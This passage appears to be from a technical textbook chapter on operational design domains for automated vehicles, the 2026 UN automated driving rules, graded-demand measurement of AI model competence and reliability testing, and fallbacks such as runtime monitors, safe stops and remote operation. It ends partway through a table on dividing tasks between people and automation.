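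Deciding what belongs on the list can also be hard. In May 2026, experts preparing the UN rules considered a proposal from the organisation Sentient Futures to count animals as road users. According to the session reports in UNECE's *ADS* (2026), some experts asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects. The draft already described animal behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists. The experts postponed the decision to a later meeting.

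### From the vehicle to its software

A limit for a vehicle doesn't translate directly into a limit for the software inside it. The shuttle's pedestrian detector receives pixels, and no particular pattern of pixels corresponds to 5 mm of rain per hour. The same shower might leave one image clear and put a large drop over the pedestrian in the next, depending on the wind and the lens. The shuttle can therefore be within its ODD while the detector receives images unlike any in its training data.

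Christensen and colleagues report that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency applies the idea of an operational design domain (ODD) to AI-based systems and, by extension, to their machine-learning components. The shuttle's detector would therefore need a second description, in terms such as brightness, blur and the height of a pedestrian in pixels. Engineers would then need to show by testing that the conditions in which the vehicle is allowed to operate produce images within the detector's limits.

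This is harder if the software has no separate detector. *End-to-end* driving systems use a single AI model for the whole task, from perception to decisions. In October 2026, Japan proposed that the UN working group examine whether such systems need their own requirements. Japan noted that outsiders can see little of how these models reach decisions and that investigators may struggle to find the cause of an accident. The proposal is listed with UNECE's *GTR26 and UN R185 Guidance and Interpretation Document* (2026).

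### Starting from the hazards

Osborne and Hawkins, of the University of York, suggest starting with a rough description of the environment and adding a detail only when a safety analysis shows that it matters. An analyst who instead records the clothing, height and headgear of everyone a robot might meet will end up requiring the robot to recognise all of it, even though most of it has no bearing on safety.

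The *context of safe operation* combines what surrounds the system, what the system can do by itself, and what it is doing at the time. Analysts need to consider these together. For example, if an automated shuttle's front lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) fails, the danger depends on whether the shuttle is crossing a junction or standing at a stop.

The work goes round in a cycle. Engineers make design decisions, update the description, analyse it for hazards, and write safety requirements and restrictions. Each new design decision starts the cycle again. Osborne and Hawkins applied it to robots that carry small packages around an office building:

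1. *First round.* The description covered little more than rooms, corridors, a lift and the working day, with stairs and toilets off limits. The safety analysis produced requirements to keep a minimum distance from obstacles and to detect moving objects in time. It also identified stationary objects that sensors might miss.
2. *Second round.* The team chose sensors, then added the building's lighting and three awkward objects to the description: a cardboard box, an office chair on five castors and a transparent container. In laboratory tests, no single sensor detected all three in every kind of light. To find stationary objects in the dark, the robot needed at least its lidar and its point cloud (a set of measured positions in three dimensions). This became a requirement for the minimum working equipment.
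3. *Third round.* The analysis had shown which combinations of faults and conditions would take the robot outside its normal limits, so the team needed equipment to monitor them.

One such combination was light of 11 lux or less, a lighting failure and a broken infrared camera, which together would leave a robot effectively blind. A list of weather and lighting limits would not have revealed this combination, because it includes a fault in the machine. From this finding, the designers learned that they needed to monitor the light level, the lamps and the camera's condition. In some combinations a robot can continue safely with restrictions, such as a lower speed, and Osborne and Hawkins call the corresponding description a *reduced operational domain model*.

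The method keeps the description short by including only the conditions that the safety analysis identifies as relevant. If the analysts don't think of a hazard, the description omits the condition behind it. Osborne and Hawkins had tried the approach on only one application, built their models by hand, and had not yet integrated it with ordinary safety engineering.

### Starting from the data

Christensen and colleagues reverse the usual order. Instead of asking experts to draw the boundary before development, they calculate it from records of real conditions. Each record is a point with a value for every parameter, such as rainfall and light. The method works as follows:

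1. Engineers divide the records into conditions that belong in the ODD and conditions known to be outside it. They merge near-duplicates among the acceptable ones.
2. Each remaining acceptable record becomes an *anchor*. The method gives it a bell-shaped score that is 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 with distance. For one parameter, the score of a new condition x from anchor i is αᵢ(x) = exp(−(x − xᵢ)² ÷ 2sᵢ²), where sᵢ sets the width of the bell.
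3. The method combines the scores from all N anchors: α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x)). The result is always between 0 and 1, and it is high if x is close to at least one anchor.
4. A condition is inside the ODD if its combined score reaches a threshold. Engineers set the threshold using acceptable records they had held back, so that it wrongly excludes no more than an agreed share of them.
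5. Every condition known to be outside must score below a lower ceiling. If one scores too high, the method narrows the bell that contributes most to its score, and repeats this until all of them pass.

Suppose engineers have acceptable records at 1 and 3 mm of rain per hour, both with a width of 1, and set the threshold at 0.5 and the ceiling for failures at 0.3. A rate of 2 mm scores 0.61 from each anchor and 0.85 combined, so it is inside. A rate of 6 mm scores 0.01, so it is outside. Now suppose the system has also failed at 4 mm, which scores 0.61. Halving the squared width of the bell at 3 mm lowers the score at 4 mm to 0.37, and halving it again lowers the score to 0.14, below the ceiling. The 2 mm condition still scores 0.66 and stays inside.

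With several parameters, the same procedure can produce an irregular shape. This is its main advantage over drawing the smallest convex boundary around the acceptable records, which may enclose conditions that don't belong in the ODD. Given suitable records, the procedure could exclude the combination of dim light, water and a slope. The same inputs always give the same ODD, regardless of the order of the records, so an assessor can reproduce it. Christensen and colleagues avoided using neural networks to draw the boundary, partly because a learned boundary would need an ODD of its own.

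The calculation is automatic, but it depends on people having labelled the records correctly. A condition is included in the ODD because someone labelled similar records acceptable, and engineers still have to show separately that the system works there. They are also likely to have the fewest records of dangerous conditions. The method can only use what someone measured. If nobody recorded the gradient, a failure caused by a slope on a rainy day will look like one caused by the rain.

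The York method is better for identifying which conditions matter, and the data method is better for drawing a boundary once engineers have measured those conditions. A designer could use the York method to choose the parameters for the data method, though neither group tested this.

### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. The forum is part of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), but its members include the United States, China and Japan. The rules consist of two texts with closely matched technical requirements (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template that each country can choose whether to put into law. UN Regulation No. 185 binds the countries that apply it, and they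 recognise one another's approvals. It is not yet in force, because a notice dated 30 July gave the parties six months to object (United Nations, 2026). It will take effect after that unless more than a fifth of them object.

The rules cover systems that do all of the driving within a defined ODD, which means SAE Level 3 and above. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the January draft, lists what a manufacturer must describe: the geographic limits, the type and condition of the roads, their speed limits, the weather and lighting, and the other road users and traffic. The manufacturer chooses the limits. An earlier UN regulation on automated lane keeping was stricter, defining the ODD as conditions "within the boundaries fixed by this regulation" (quoted by the French transport directorate DGITM, 2022).

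The manufacturer must then present a *safety case*, a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The evidence has to combine simulation, controlled tests and real-world data (Gardner, 2026, *UN Automated Driving Regulation*). Regulators check whether the manufacturer's scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions. After launch, the manufacturer must monitor the vehicles and report safety incidents, which could reveal conditions that the ODD left out.

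The system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Sidley quotes draft requirements that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision" and that it "shall aim to mitigate" the severity of a collision it can't avoid. The draft gave no numerical targets for either requirement. According to UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026), Japan's representative told the forum in March that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests.

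This approach makes sense because no fixed set of tests could cover all the combinations even in the shuttle's short ODD, and manufacturers could tune their systems to pass a known test. But it leaves a lot to the judgement of whoever reviews the safety case. For example, the standard doesn't settle how well a system should drive in thick fog, because a careful driver might slow to a crawl or refuse to set out. A manufacturer can also make the standard easier to meet by choosing an undemanding ODD, which is a legitimate way to make a modest system safe, provided the vehicle stays within it.

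Comparing approved vehicles may also be difficult. UNECE's *ADS IWG* lists a common taxonomy for describing ODDs among the topics missing from the original rules and open for later work.

UNECE's proposed *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) also covers vehicles that move to a new area. The manufacturer may not need to change the ODD if the new area falls within its existing limits, but must amend the safety case if traffic laws or behaviour there differ from those the system has shown it can handle. A robotaxi company could therefore need new evidence before it starts in a second city, even if the roads and weather are the same as in the first.

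### Aircraft and farm machinery

EASA's definition of an ODD is similar to the one for cars, but the parameters differ. For instance, altitude matters to an aircraft, and its landing speed depends on weather and visibility. Christensen and colleagues tested their method on an aviation case and on synthetic data.

Farm machines need more than a change of parameters, because they drive and work at the same time. Felske and colleagues point out that the work usually determines a machine's speed, path and timing. An ODD for a combine harvester therefore has to cover the soil, the type of crop and its stage of growth. A field that was inside the ODD in spring may be outside it by summer just because the crop has grown.

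Felske and colleagues start from the PEGASUS project's six-layer model of road scenarios, which covers road layout, infrastructure, temporary changes, moving objects, environmental conditions and digital information. They add a seventh layer for the farm work. They derive scenarios from the model and check them against the ODD, revising the description until it is complete and consistent. They demonstrated the method with constructed examples, so they have not yet shown that it covers what a real field contains.

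Off-road, a sharp boundary can be misleading. Felske and colleagues describe a NATO standard that uses slope, soil strength and moisture to estimate the probability that a military vehicle can cross a piece of ground. The standard also records whether each value was measured, inferred or assumed, so a planner can see when a route looks passable only because someone assumed the soil was firm enough.

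## Measuring the competence of AI models against graded demands

Engineers can specify a vehicle's operational design domain in metres, lux and millimetres of rain. But an AI language model's environment is whatever people ask it to do, and no instrument measures how demanding a request is. Developers usually report a model's competence as its average score on a *benchmark*, a fixed set of test questions with known answers.

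An average score depends on the questions as much as on the model. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small DeepSeek reasoning model that took four tests, all supposed to measure reasoning. It scored 90.5% on GSM8K (school arithmetic problems), 59.1% on GPQA (graduate-level science), and 61.8% and 13.3% on the easy and hard versions of OlymMATH (competition mathematics). The scores don't show how hard the questions were, so an engineer who wants help with calculations can't tell which score to expect. An average used as a prediction also gives the easiest question in a test the same chance of success as the hardest.

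### Grading the questions first

Zhou and colleagues' method, ADeLe (annotated demand levels), grades the demands of each question on 18 rubrics before any model answers it. Eleven rubrics cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other people's minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The last two cover how unusual the question is and how much work it involves, which can make it harder without requiring more ability. For example, ten easy sums marked as a single question are harder to get right than one sum, but they take no more skill with numbers. A nineteenth figure records how hard the answer is to guess.

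Each rubric runs from 0 (no demand) to 5 or above, with three sample questions at each level. As a rule of thumb, one person in 100 could answer a level 3 question and one in 10,000 a level 5 question. Nobody has calibrated this rule against real people, and one of the paper's own examples doesn't fit it. In the Sally–Anne test, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the person tested has to realise that Sally will look in the basket. Zhou and colleagues suggest this may be level 4 for understanding other minds, which would mean only one person in 1,000 could pass, yet most five-year-olds do. It is safer to use the levels to rank questions by difficulty than to estimate how many people could answer them.

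The language model GPT-4o graded 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, giving almost 290,000 grades. To check these, five people graded a sample of 50 questions for each demand, with three people per question, and then met to settle their larger differences. GPT-4o's agreement with the settled grades averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good. All five people co-wrote the paper, so outsiders might agree less.

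### From a curve to an ability

Zhou and colleagues then ran 15 models on the questions and drew a curve for each model and each demand. For knowledge of natural science, for example, they sorted the questions by level on that rubric and kept only those in which no other demand was higher. Otherwise, a model that failed a question with easy chemistry but difficult logic would appear weak at chemistry. They fitted a logistic curve, the same S-shape as in the margin formula, to the success rate at each level. The model's *ability* is the level at which the curve falls to 50%.

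For Llama-3.1-405B, a model from Meta, 3,785 questions remained after the sorting. It answered 62% of them correctly, and its curve of success rate against demand crossed 50% at 4.3. If a tester added 500 copies of each of the 699 hardest questions, the model's average score would drop below 40%, but its ability would stay at 4.3 because its success rate at each level of demand wouldn't change.

These scales help explain the DeepSeek model's scores. Its abilities were 4.5 in quantitative reasoning, 4.3 in logical reasoning and 4.2 in forming abstractions. A typical GSM8K question demands 2, 1 and 0, well below the model's abilities. Questions in the hard version of OlymMATH demand about 4 on these scales and sometimes 5, so the model is close to its 50% point on several demands at once, and a score well below half is unsurprising. GPQA demands less reasoning than the easy version of OlymMATH,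 but it also requires scientific knowledge, which lowers the score.

The grades can also show that a benchmark doesn't measure what its name suggests. Zhou and colleagues checked whether each benchmark's questions demanded a substantial and varied amount of the ability it was meant to test (a mean level of at least 2 and a standard deviation of at least 1) and little of anything else (a mean below 2). None of the 20 benchmarks did well on both counts. One set of civil service exam questions was meant to test logical reasoning, but the demand that varied enough to count was for knowledge of applied and social science. An employer who used it to choose a model for logical reasoning would be selecting partly for that knowledge.

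### How well the grades predict success

A grading scheme is useful for matching a model to a task only if it predicts results on questions the model hasn't tried. For each of the 15 models, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees, to estimate the chance of success from a question's 19 grades. They compared these forests with a language model they had trained to predict success from the question's text, and with a method that needs less computation and uses the average meaning of the question's words.

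They scored the predictions by *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. If one question is picked at random from those the model got right and another from those it got wrong, AUROC is the probability that the predictor gave the first a higher chance of success. A perfect predictor scores 1 and a coin toss scores 0.5. A benchmark average also scores 0.5, because it predicts the same chance of success for every question.

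| Questions to predict | Demand grades | Trained language model | Word meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Tasks left out of the training | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Benchmarks left out of the training | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

The figures for the demand grades are the same in the version published in *Nature* in April 2026 as in the preprint that Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) released under the same title. Predictions from the grades were no better than the trained language model's on familiar tasks, but they were better on unfamiliar material. They took four seconds of computing per model on a laptop chip, while the language model took 300 hours on a specialised one. The predicted chances of success differed from the actual success rates by an average of about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 on new benchmarks.

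The bottom row usually applies to someone deciding whether to deploy a model, since a workplace seldom resembles the test set. A predictor with an AUROC of 0.75 can help choose which of several models should receive a request, or which requests a person should look at first. It is a poor basis for trusting any single answer, because if one question the model got right is paired with one it got wrong, the predictor gives the second a higher chance of success in a quarter of cases.

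The average also conceals a difference between models. In the preprint's model-by-model results, the figure for GPT-4o was 0.88 on familiar tasks and 0.83 on new benchmarks, while the figure for OpenAI's o1, the most accurate of the 15 models, fell from 0.85 to 0.71. Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop to a shortage of very hard questions and to benchmarks whose demands barely overlap. If they are right, the method will work worst on the strongest models until someone adds harder questions.

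These predictions don't test the idea of a margin directly, because the random forest learned which grades went with failure and never subtracted a demand from an ability. The results are therefore better evidence for the demand grades than for the 50% figures. The test also covered only questions with one short valid answer that a machine could mark. Zhou and colleagues dropped about 12% of these because two AI graders weren't both confident of the same verdict on GPT-4o's answer.

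None of the 15 models is newer than early 2025, and the oldest could barely follow instructions. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) reports that AI "can reason – but only to a point". That point was the limit of these particular models, and it is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. The lasting result is that people who disagreed over whether AI could reason had been using tests with very different demands.

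### Matching models to jobs

Prunty and colleagues used the same kind of grading to examine which work an organisation might hand over to an AI model. They profiled six models from Google and OpenAI on 19,535 questions, using the margin formula to estimate competence. GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash each graded the questions for 18 abilities. The researchers dropped attention and prospective memory (remembering to do something later) because the two graders agreed so poorly on them, which leaves a gap for anyone choosing a model to watch for rare events. They merged the other 16 abilities into eight because questions that needed one often needed another.

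Across the six models, competence averaged 5.6 for semantic memory (knowledge of facts and meanings), 4.0 for language, 2.0 for planning and 0.3 for object permanence (keeping track of things that are out of sight). Success rates on questions that needed these abilities were much closer together, at 59%, 59%, 57% and 46%. The 5.6 should be treated with some caution because no question in the set had a demand of 5. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest overall competence, and its clearest lead was in planning, where it scored 4.3 and the next model scored 2.4.

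The researchers also surveyed employees in six kinds of job, from warehousing to sales. Of the 539 people who responded, 410 passed the quality checks. Each person chose the five most important activities in their role from a list of 18. For each activity, they designed an imaginary "robot helper" by dividing 100 points among five abilities they had picked. Planning, language, and memory for facts, procedures and the task in hand received the most points for almost every activity.

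To score a model for an activity, Prunty and colleagues averaged its competences, weighted by these points. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first for all 18 activities. The researchers warn that the points measure how much an ability matters to a task, not how much of that ability the task demands, so the scores do not test whether a model meets any demand. The ranking therefore does not show that the model can do the work.

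Suppose employees give planning 60 points and language 40, both for arranging a team lunch and for evacuating a hospital. A model with a competence of 2 in planning and 4 in language scores (0.6 × 2) + (0.4 × 4) = 2.8 for each task. If the lunch has a planning demand of 1 and the evacuation has one of 4, the model's planning margins are 2 − 1 = 1 and 2 − 4 = −2. The model therefore gets the same score for a task it would probably manage and one it would probably fail.

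The survey has another weakness that bears on safety. Employees seldom chose object permanence, perhaps because people keep track of hidden objects without noticing. It was also the models' weakest ability, so the scores gave little weight to one of the most likely sources of failure. But the profiles describe models working alone, and software that records where everything is could make up for their poor object permanence.

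Prunty and colleagues suggest using the scores to shortlist models for trials, much as an employer might use an aptitude test before a probationary period. That seems about right. Using the scores for more than a shortlist would require grading the work itself with the same rubrics as the test questions, which they considered impractical for most organisations.

### Why 50% is too low a threshold

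A model with an ability of 4.3 fails half the questions with a demand of 4.3. The 50% point suits measurement because the curve is steepest there, but a system working at that point is too unreliable to depend on. By the margin formula with an intercept of 0, 90% success takes a margin of 2.2, 99% takes 4.6 and 99.9% takes 6.9. The highest competence that Prunty and colleagues found in any model was about 6.3, for semantic memory. By this formula, even that model would fall short of 99.9% on questions with a demand of only 1.

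Those figures are also based on the assumption that failures decline smoothly as questions get easier. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 recent models on questions that are easy for people, such as how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Their 544 questions form 136 families, each with an original and three variants that change names, order or layout but keep the same logic and difficulty. Each model tried every question six times. From the results, they calculated the chance of getting a question right on a single try and the chance of getting a whole family right on all 16 tries, four for each question.

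| Model | Single try | All 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The five most consistent models scored between 96% and 98% on a single try but averaged 85.8% on all 16 tries. Small differences in the single-try score, the usual headline figure, became large differences in consistency. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind on consistency.

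The drop would be steeper if every try had the same independent risk of failure. GPT-6.2 Astra would have got through 16 tries without a failure only 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶), and Claude Opus 5.5 23% of the time. They did better because their failures cluster. On average across the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and the other half from questions it got right on some tries and wrong on others. Asking again or taking a majority vote helps only with the second kind.

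The variants show that demand grades can miss what makes a question hard for a model. A rubric should grade them alike because they were written to be equally difficult. But when one of the 12 most consistent models failed any question in a family of four, it usually failed only one and solved the other three every time. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. That question's difficulty for people doesn't explain the failures, and a margin based on demand grades would not have predicted them.

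Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed, so the results overstate how often models fail on easy questions in general. Individuals working without tools answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, even after the researchers had removed those that two or more of four people got wrong. The best models scored higher on a single try. People did worst on logic and arithmetic and best on pictures, while the models did the reverse, and about 73% of the models' wrong answers came from misreading an image. A supervisor who judges a model's limits by what people find hard will look for errors on the wrong kinds of question.

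Competence also depended on how long the model reasoned before answering, which users can often set. With less reasoning, Gemini 4 Carbon's consistency fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on visual ones. A statement of a model's competence should therefore include this setting among its conditions.

### Real work

Most jobs are longer and messier than a test question. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) describes giving models the regular work of the researchers' own employer, the research group Epoch AI, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to gather context and use tools, and the testers held them to the standard they expect of colleagues. The highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% of the marks. Hong and colleagues give several reasons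 why benchmarks suggest greater competence than this. Benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade and often compare models with earlier AI instead of with human work, and developers sometimes train models for them.

A month later, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the successors of both leaders. None met the employee standard. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were almost level at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark results, but on the work tasks GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Fable 5.2. On Humanity's First Exam, GPT-6.2 Astra was almost 19 points ahead on consistency. Which of the two is more competent therefore depends on the work.

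Epoch's tasks come from a single organisation, and a partial mark isn't a probability of success. But the standard the work must meet matters more to a designer than the average mark. A report that meets 82% of its requirements may be a helpful draft for a colleague who will check it, but useless or dangerous to someone who acts on it without checking it.

### How many trials without a failure

When a failure could do serious harm, designers need to measure the failure rate on the task itself. The simplest plan is to run a fixed number of trials, n, and accept the system only if it never fails. If the trials are independent and the system fails each one with probability p, its chance of being accepted is (1 − p)ⁿ.

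Suppose the designers want 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. They need enough trials that a system failing exactly 1 time in 1,000 would have at most a 5% chance of getting through:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995.

The number of failure-free trials needed to show that a system meets a limit on its failure rate is roughly 3 divided by that limit. A limit of 1 in a million takes about 3 million trials, and the aviation target of 1 in a billion per flying hour would take about 3 billion hours, or 340,000 years.

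The plan will also reject some good systems. A system that fails only 1 time in 10,000, a tenth of the limit, still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 2,995 trials. After a failure, the testers can't repeat the test until the system passes, because a bad system would eventually pass that way. They could decide in advance to allow one failure, but they would then need about 4,740 trials.

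The first assumption to fail is that the trials are independent. If a model tends to get a given question either always right or always wrong, as often happened in Humanity's First Exam, then 3,000 trials made up of 30 tries at each of 100 questions give little more information than 100 independent trials. A hundred independent trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below 3%.

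The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble the work to come. Suppose a model that reads delivery forms never misreads a typed form but gets 1 in 20 handwritten ones wrong. At the depot where the designers test it, 1% of forms are handwritten, so the failure rate is 1 in 2,000, and the model has a 22% chance of passing a 3,000-form test. If it passes, the conclusion that it meets the limit is correct for that depot. The company then installs it at a second depot, where 30% of forms are handwritten and the failure rate is 1.5%, fifteen times the limit. The test result doesn't apply there, even though the model is the same and the statistics were correct.

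Sometimes the model itself changes. While Kelly and colleagues were preparing their exam, Google withdrew Gemini 3.5 Flash and redirected requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash. A company that had run 3,000 error-free trials on the older model would then have been using one it had never tested. The count of trials has to start again after such a change, and arguably after a change to the instructions, the tools or the amount of reasoning.

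Designers can guard against a shift in the environment by running a separate set of trials for each important condition, such as typed and handwritten forms. Each set takes about 3,000 trials, and demand grades could help designers choose the conditions. They could also grade a sample of requests from a new site and compare it with the requests in the original trials. The old result doesn't cover the new requests if they are more demanding. Matching grades are only mildly reassuring, because the models in Humanity's First Exam often failed one variant of a question and solved three others of the same difficulty.

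## What to do when demand exceeds competence

If a system's margin is negative in some condition, its designers can simplify the environment, improve the system, make the system detect its limit and fall back to a safe state, or hand the task to a person. Most automated vehicles use several of these remedies at once.

### Simplifying the environment

Often the easiest remedy is to require less of the system. Designers can restrict the operational design domain (ODD), for example by slowing the airport shuttle to 15 km/h on dim, wet slopes. They can also give the difficult cases to someone else. The delivery company whose model misread handwritten forms could send those forms to a clerk, who would get 1% of the forms at the first depot and 30% at the second. The usual drawback of narrowing a task is that someone else has to do the part left out, or it goes undone.

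Narrowing can also have side effects. Mining companies use driverless trucks on fixed routes between loading and unloading points. Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, explains that these trucks repeat their paths so exactly that they would wear ruts into the road and make it hard for human drivers to use. Programmers therefore have to add some variation to the paths.

More often, narrowing the ODD fails because conditions on the route change. *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* (Hans and Walter, 2025) considers driverless lorries that travel between depots, mostly by motorway. Motorways suit automation because their markings and signs are consistent, but roadworks or a crash can bring temporary markings, people holding signs and instructions that overrule the usual ones. Excluding roadworks from the ODD doesn't keep them off the route, so the lorry still has to recognise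 them early enough to do something else.

### Improving the system

Designers can raise competence with better sensors, more training data or, for an AI model, more time to reason, but they have to improve the ability that falls short. The driverless car at the junction fell short only in reading a police officer's hand signals. Two more points of competence in lane-keeping would raise its average margin from 0.5 to 1.2 but would not help it understand the officer.

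The shuttle's shortfall is easier to fix. On a dim, wet slope, a sensor that detected pedestrians at 16 metres instead of 12 would give the shuttle a margin of 2.3 metres at its current speed.

Extra sensors, computers and power supplies cost more than their purchase price, because they also need wiring, testing and maintenance. Ferreira and Fallahi (2026), in *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture*, looked for savings in a computer model of an invented self-driving vehicle. They rejected any design that fell short on a safety requirement, however cheap, and the best remaining design cut lifetime costs by 5.55%. The costs were illustrative, so the figure is weak evidence about real vehicles. Rejecting inadequate designs regardless of price is still a good rule, because a low price can't make up for a missing ability.

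A changed system also needs new trials, and its users may have to relearn what it does. Merat and Louw (2020), in *Allocation of Function to Humans and Automation and the Transfer of Control*, point out that some manufacturers change how a car drives through software updates. A driver who knew the limits of the old version may then misjudge the limits of the new one.

### Detecting the limit

Some conditions will remain too demanding, so the system needs a way to recognise them. *Runtime monitoring* means checking, while a system is working, whether anyone should still rely on its results. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, distinguish three kinds of monitor for machine-learning systems:

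- An *ODD monitor* compares measured conditions, such as an aircraft's position, with the stated limits.
- An *out-of-distribution monitor* compares the input, such as a camera image, with the data that trained the model.
- An *out-of-model-scope monitor* checks the model's internal values or its output for signs of an error.

They tried all three on a model that finds the runway in pictures from a landing aircraft. The model learned from 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways, and the test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways. The model made errors on about 20% of the test images.

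The monitors were deliberately simple. The ODD monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and angles were normal for a landing. The out-of-distribution monitor flagged images with unusual brightness, colour saturation, complexity or numbers of edges. The out-of-model-scope monitor compared the model's internal values with those it had produced when it was right. The results, as percentages of all images, were:

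| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 |
| ODD | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 |
| Out-of-distribution | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 |
| Out-of-model-scope | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 |

Together, the monitors caught 48% of the errors by rejecting 41% of all the images. This was only slightly better than rejecting as many images at random, which would have caught about 41% of the errors. The model was still wrong on 18% of the images they accepted. The out-of-model-scope monitor was the most selective, rejecting 11% of the images and catching 20% of the errors.

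Large changes were easier to detect. When Dario and colleagues added heavy noise to the images, the model got 82% of them wrong, and the out-of-distribution monitor rejected every image. When they applied a moderate frosted-glass blur instead, the model got 39% wrong, and the monitor caught only about 16% of those errors.

Dario and colleagues concluded that the monitors rejected too many good results to be suitable for safety-critical use. Making a monitor stricter catches more errors but also raises more false alarms. A landing system that rejects four images in ten is of little use to a pilot, who may also learn to ignore its warnings.

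### Three cases at the boundary

Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, describe three things that can happen when an automated vehicle reaches the edge of its ODD:

- *A planned handover.* The vehicle detects a boundary ahead, such as a construction site, and a person takes over.
- *An unnoticed boundary.* The vehicle carries on outside its ODD. It may drive normally for a while, but if a part then fails, nobody has established that it can stop safely.
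- *A boundary detected in time.* The vehicle starts a safe stop while it is still inside its ODD.

An unnoticed boundary is the most dangerous of these because the vehicle neither warns anyone nor stops, so designers need a monitor for every limit in the ODD. For example, the airport shuttle's ODD allows at most 15 pedestrians within 20 metres, but if nothing on board counts them, the shuttle can exceed that limit without responding.

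Even a monitored limit can cause trouble when conditions hover around it. Brettin and colleagues give the example of a vehicle with a humidity limit of 90%, which could cross in and out of its ODD many times on a day when humidity is near that level. Designers can prevent repeated switching by requiring the humidity to fall to, say, 85% before automated driving resumes.

### A safe stop is also a task

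Engineers call the stopped state at the end of a fallback a *minimal risk condition*. The lowest risk available may still be unacceptable, such as when a car stops in the fast lane of a motorway.

To stop safely, a vehicle has to find a suitable place, steer to it and brake without surprising the traffic behind. Braking in a straight line is simpler, but it can still lead to a collision. In an earlier study, several of the same researchers simulated a remotely driven car that lost its connection on a city street and braked in its lane. If another car was following, a rear-end collision was likely even when the first car braked no harder than a human driver would.

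If fog prevents a car's cameras from finding the edge of the road, it also prevents the car from pulling over. Designers therefore have to calculate a margin for the stop as well as for normal driving. The car has to begin stopping before the fog is too thick, or use sensors that still work in fog. Some systems, such as aircraft in flight, cannot stop. For the A320 at Warsaw, the equivalent was to abandon the landing and climb away.

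The choice of fallback also affects what designers have to build. Ferreira and Fallahi point out that a vehicle that must keep driving after a fault may need different hardware from one that only has to stop. Stopping is less demanding, but it leaves the passengers stranded and may block the road.

### Help from a distance

Remote operators can get a stranded vehicle moving again. In *remote assistance*, a person advises the vehicle, for example by marking a route around an obstacle, and the automated system drives. In *remote driving*, the person steers, accelerates and brakes.

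According to Hans and Walter, the robotaxi companies Waymo and Zoox chose remote assistance, which is simpler to add to an automated vehicle than remote driving. But the vehicle usually has to stop before the person can help, and then drives no better than before. A remote driver can take over a moving vehicle and use human judgement to get through roadworks, but needs a faster and steadier connection. Hans works for Vay, a company that provides remote driving, and the two compared the methods by reasoning about them rather than testing them, so their preference for remote driving needs independent support.

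Suppose a driverless car reaches roadworks outside its ODD, a remote driver takes over, and the connection fails halfway through. The remote driver can no longer steer. The automated system might stop the car, but it needed help because it was not built for roadworks. Brettin and colleagues note that some would call this arrangement a paradox. A second network connection makes a failure less likely but can't rule it out, because the manufacturer doesn't control the phone masts.

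One proposal would allow remote operation only where the vehicle can still reach a minimal risk condition by itself, using a separate system built solely for that purpose. That system would have to handle roadworks well enough to stop, but not to finish the journey. This requirement limits how far a remote operator can extend a vehicle's operational design domain. The proposal is a concept illustrated with an example, so its cost and reliability in a real vehicle are unknown.

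### Which tasks suit people

Handing a task to a person helps only if that person can do it better than the machine. Missy Cummings, an engineer who studies how people work with automation, extended Rasmussen's three levels of behaviour to help designers divide work between people and machines. She added *expertise* above knowledge-based behaviour, as well as *uncertainty*, which can come from the surroundings, the machine or the person. In her scheme, people become more useful as uncertainty and the need for expertise grow.

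| Type of task | Cummings's advice in 2014 |
|---|---|
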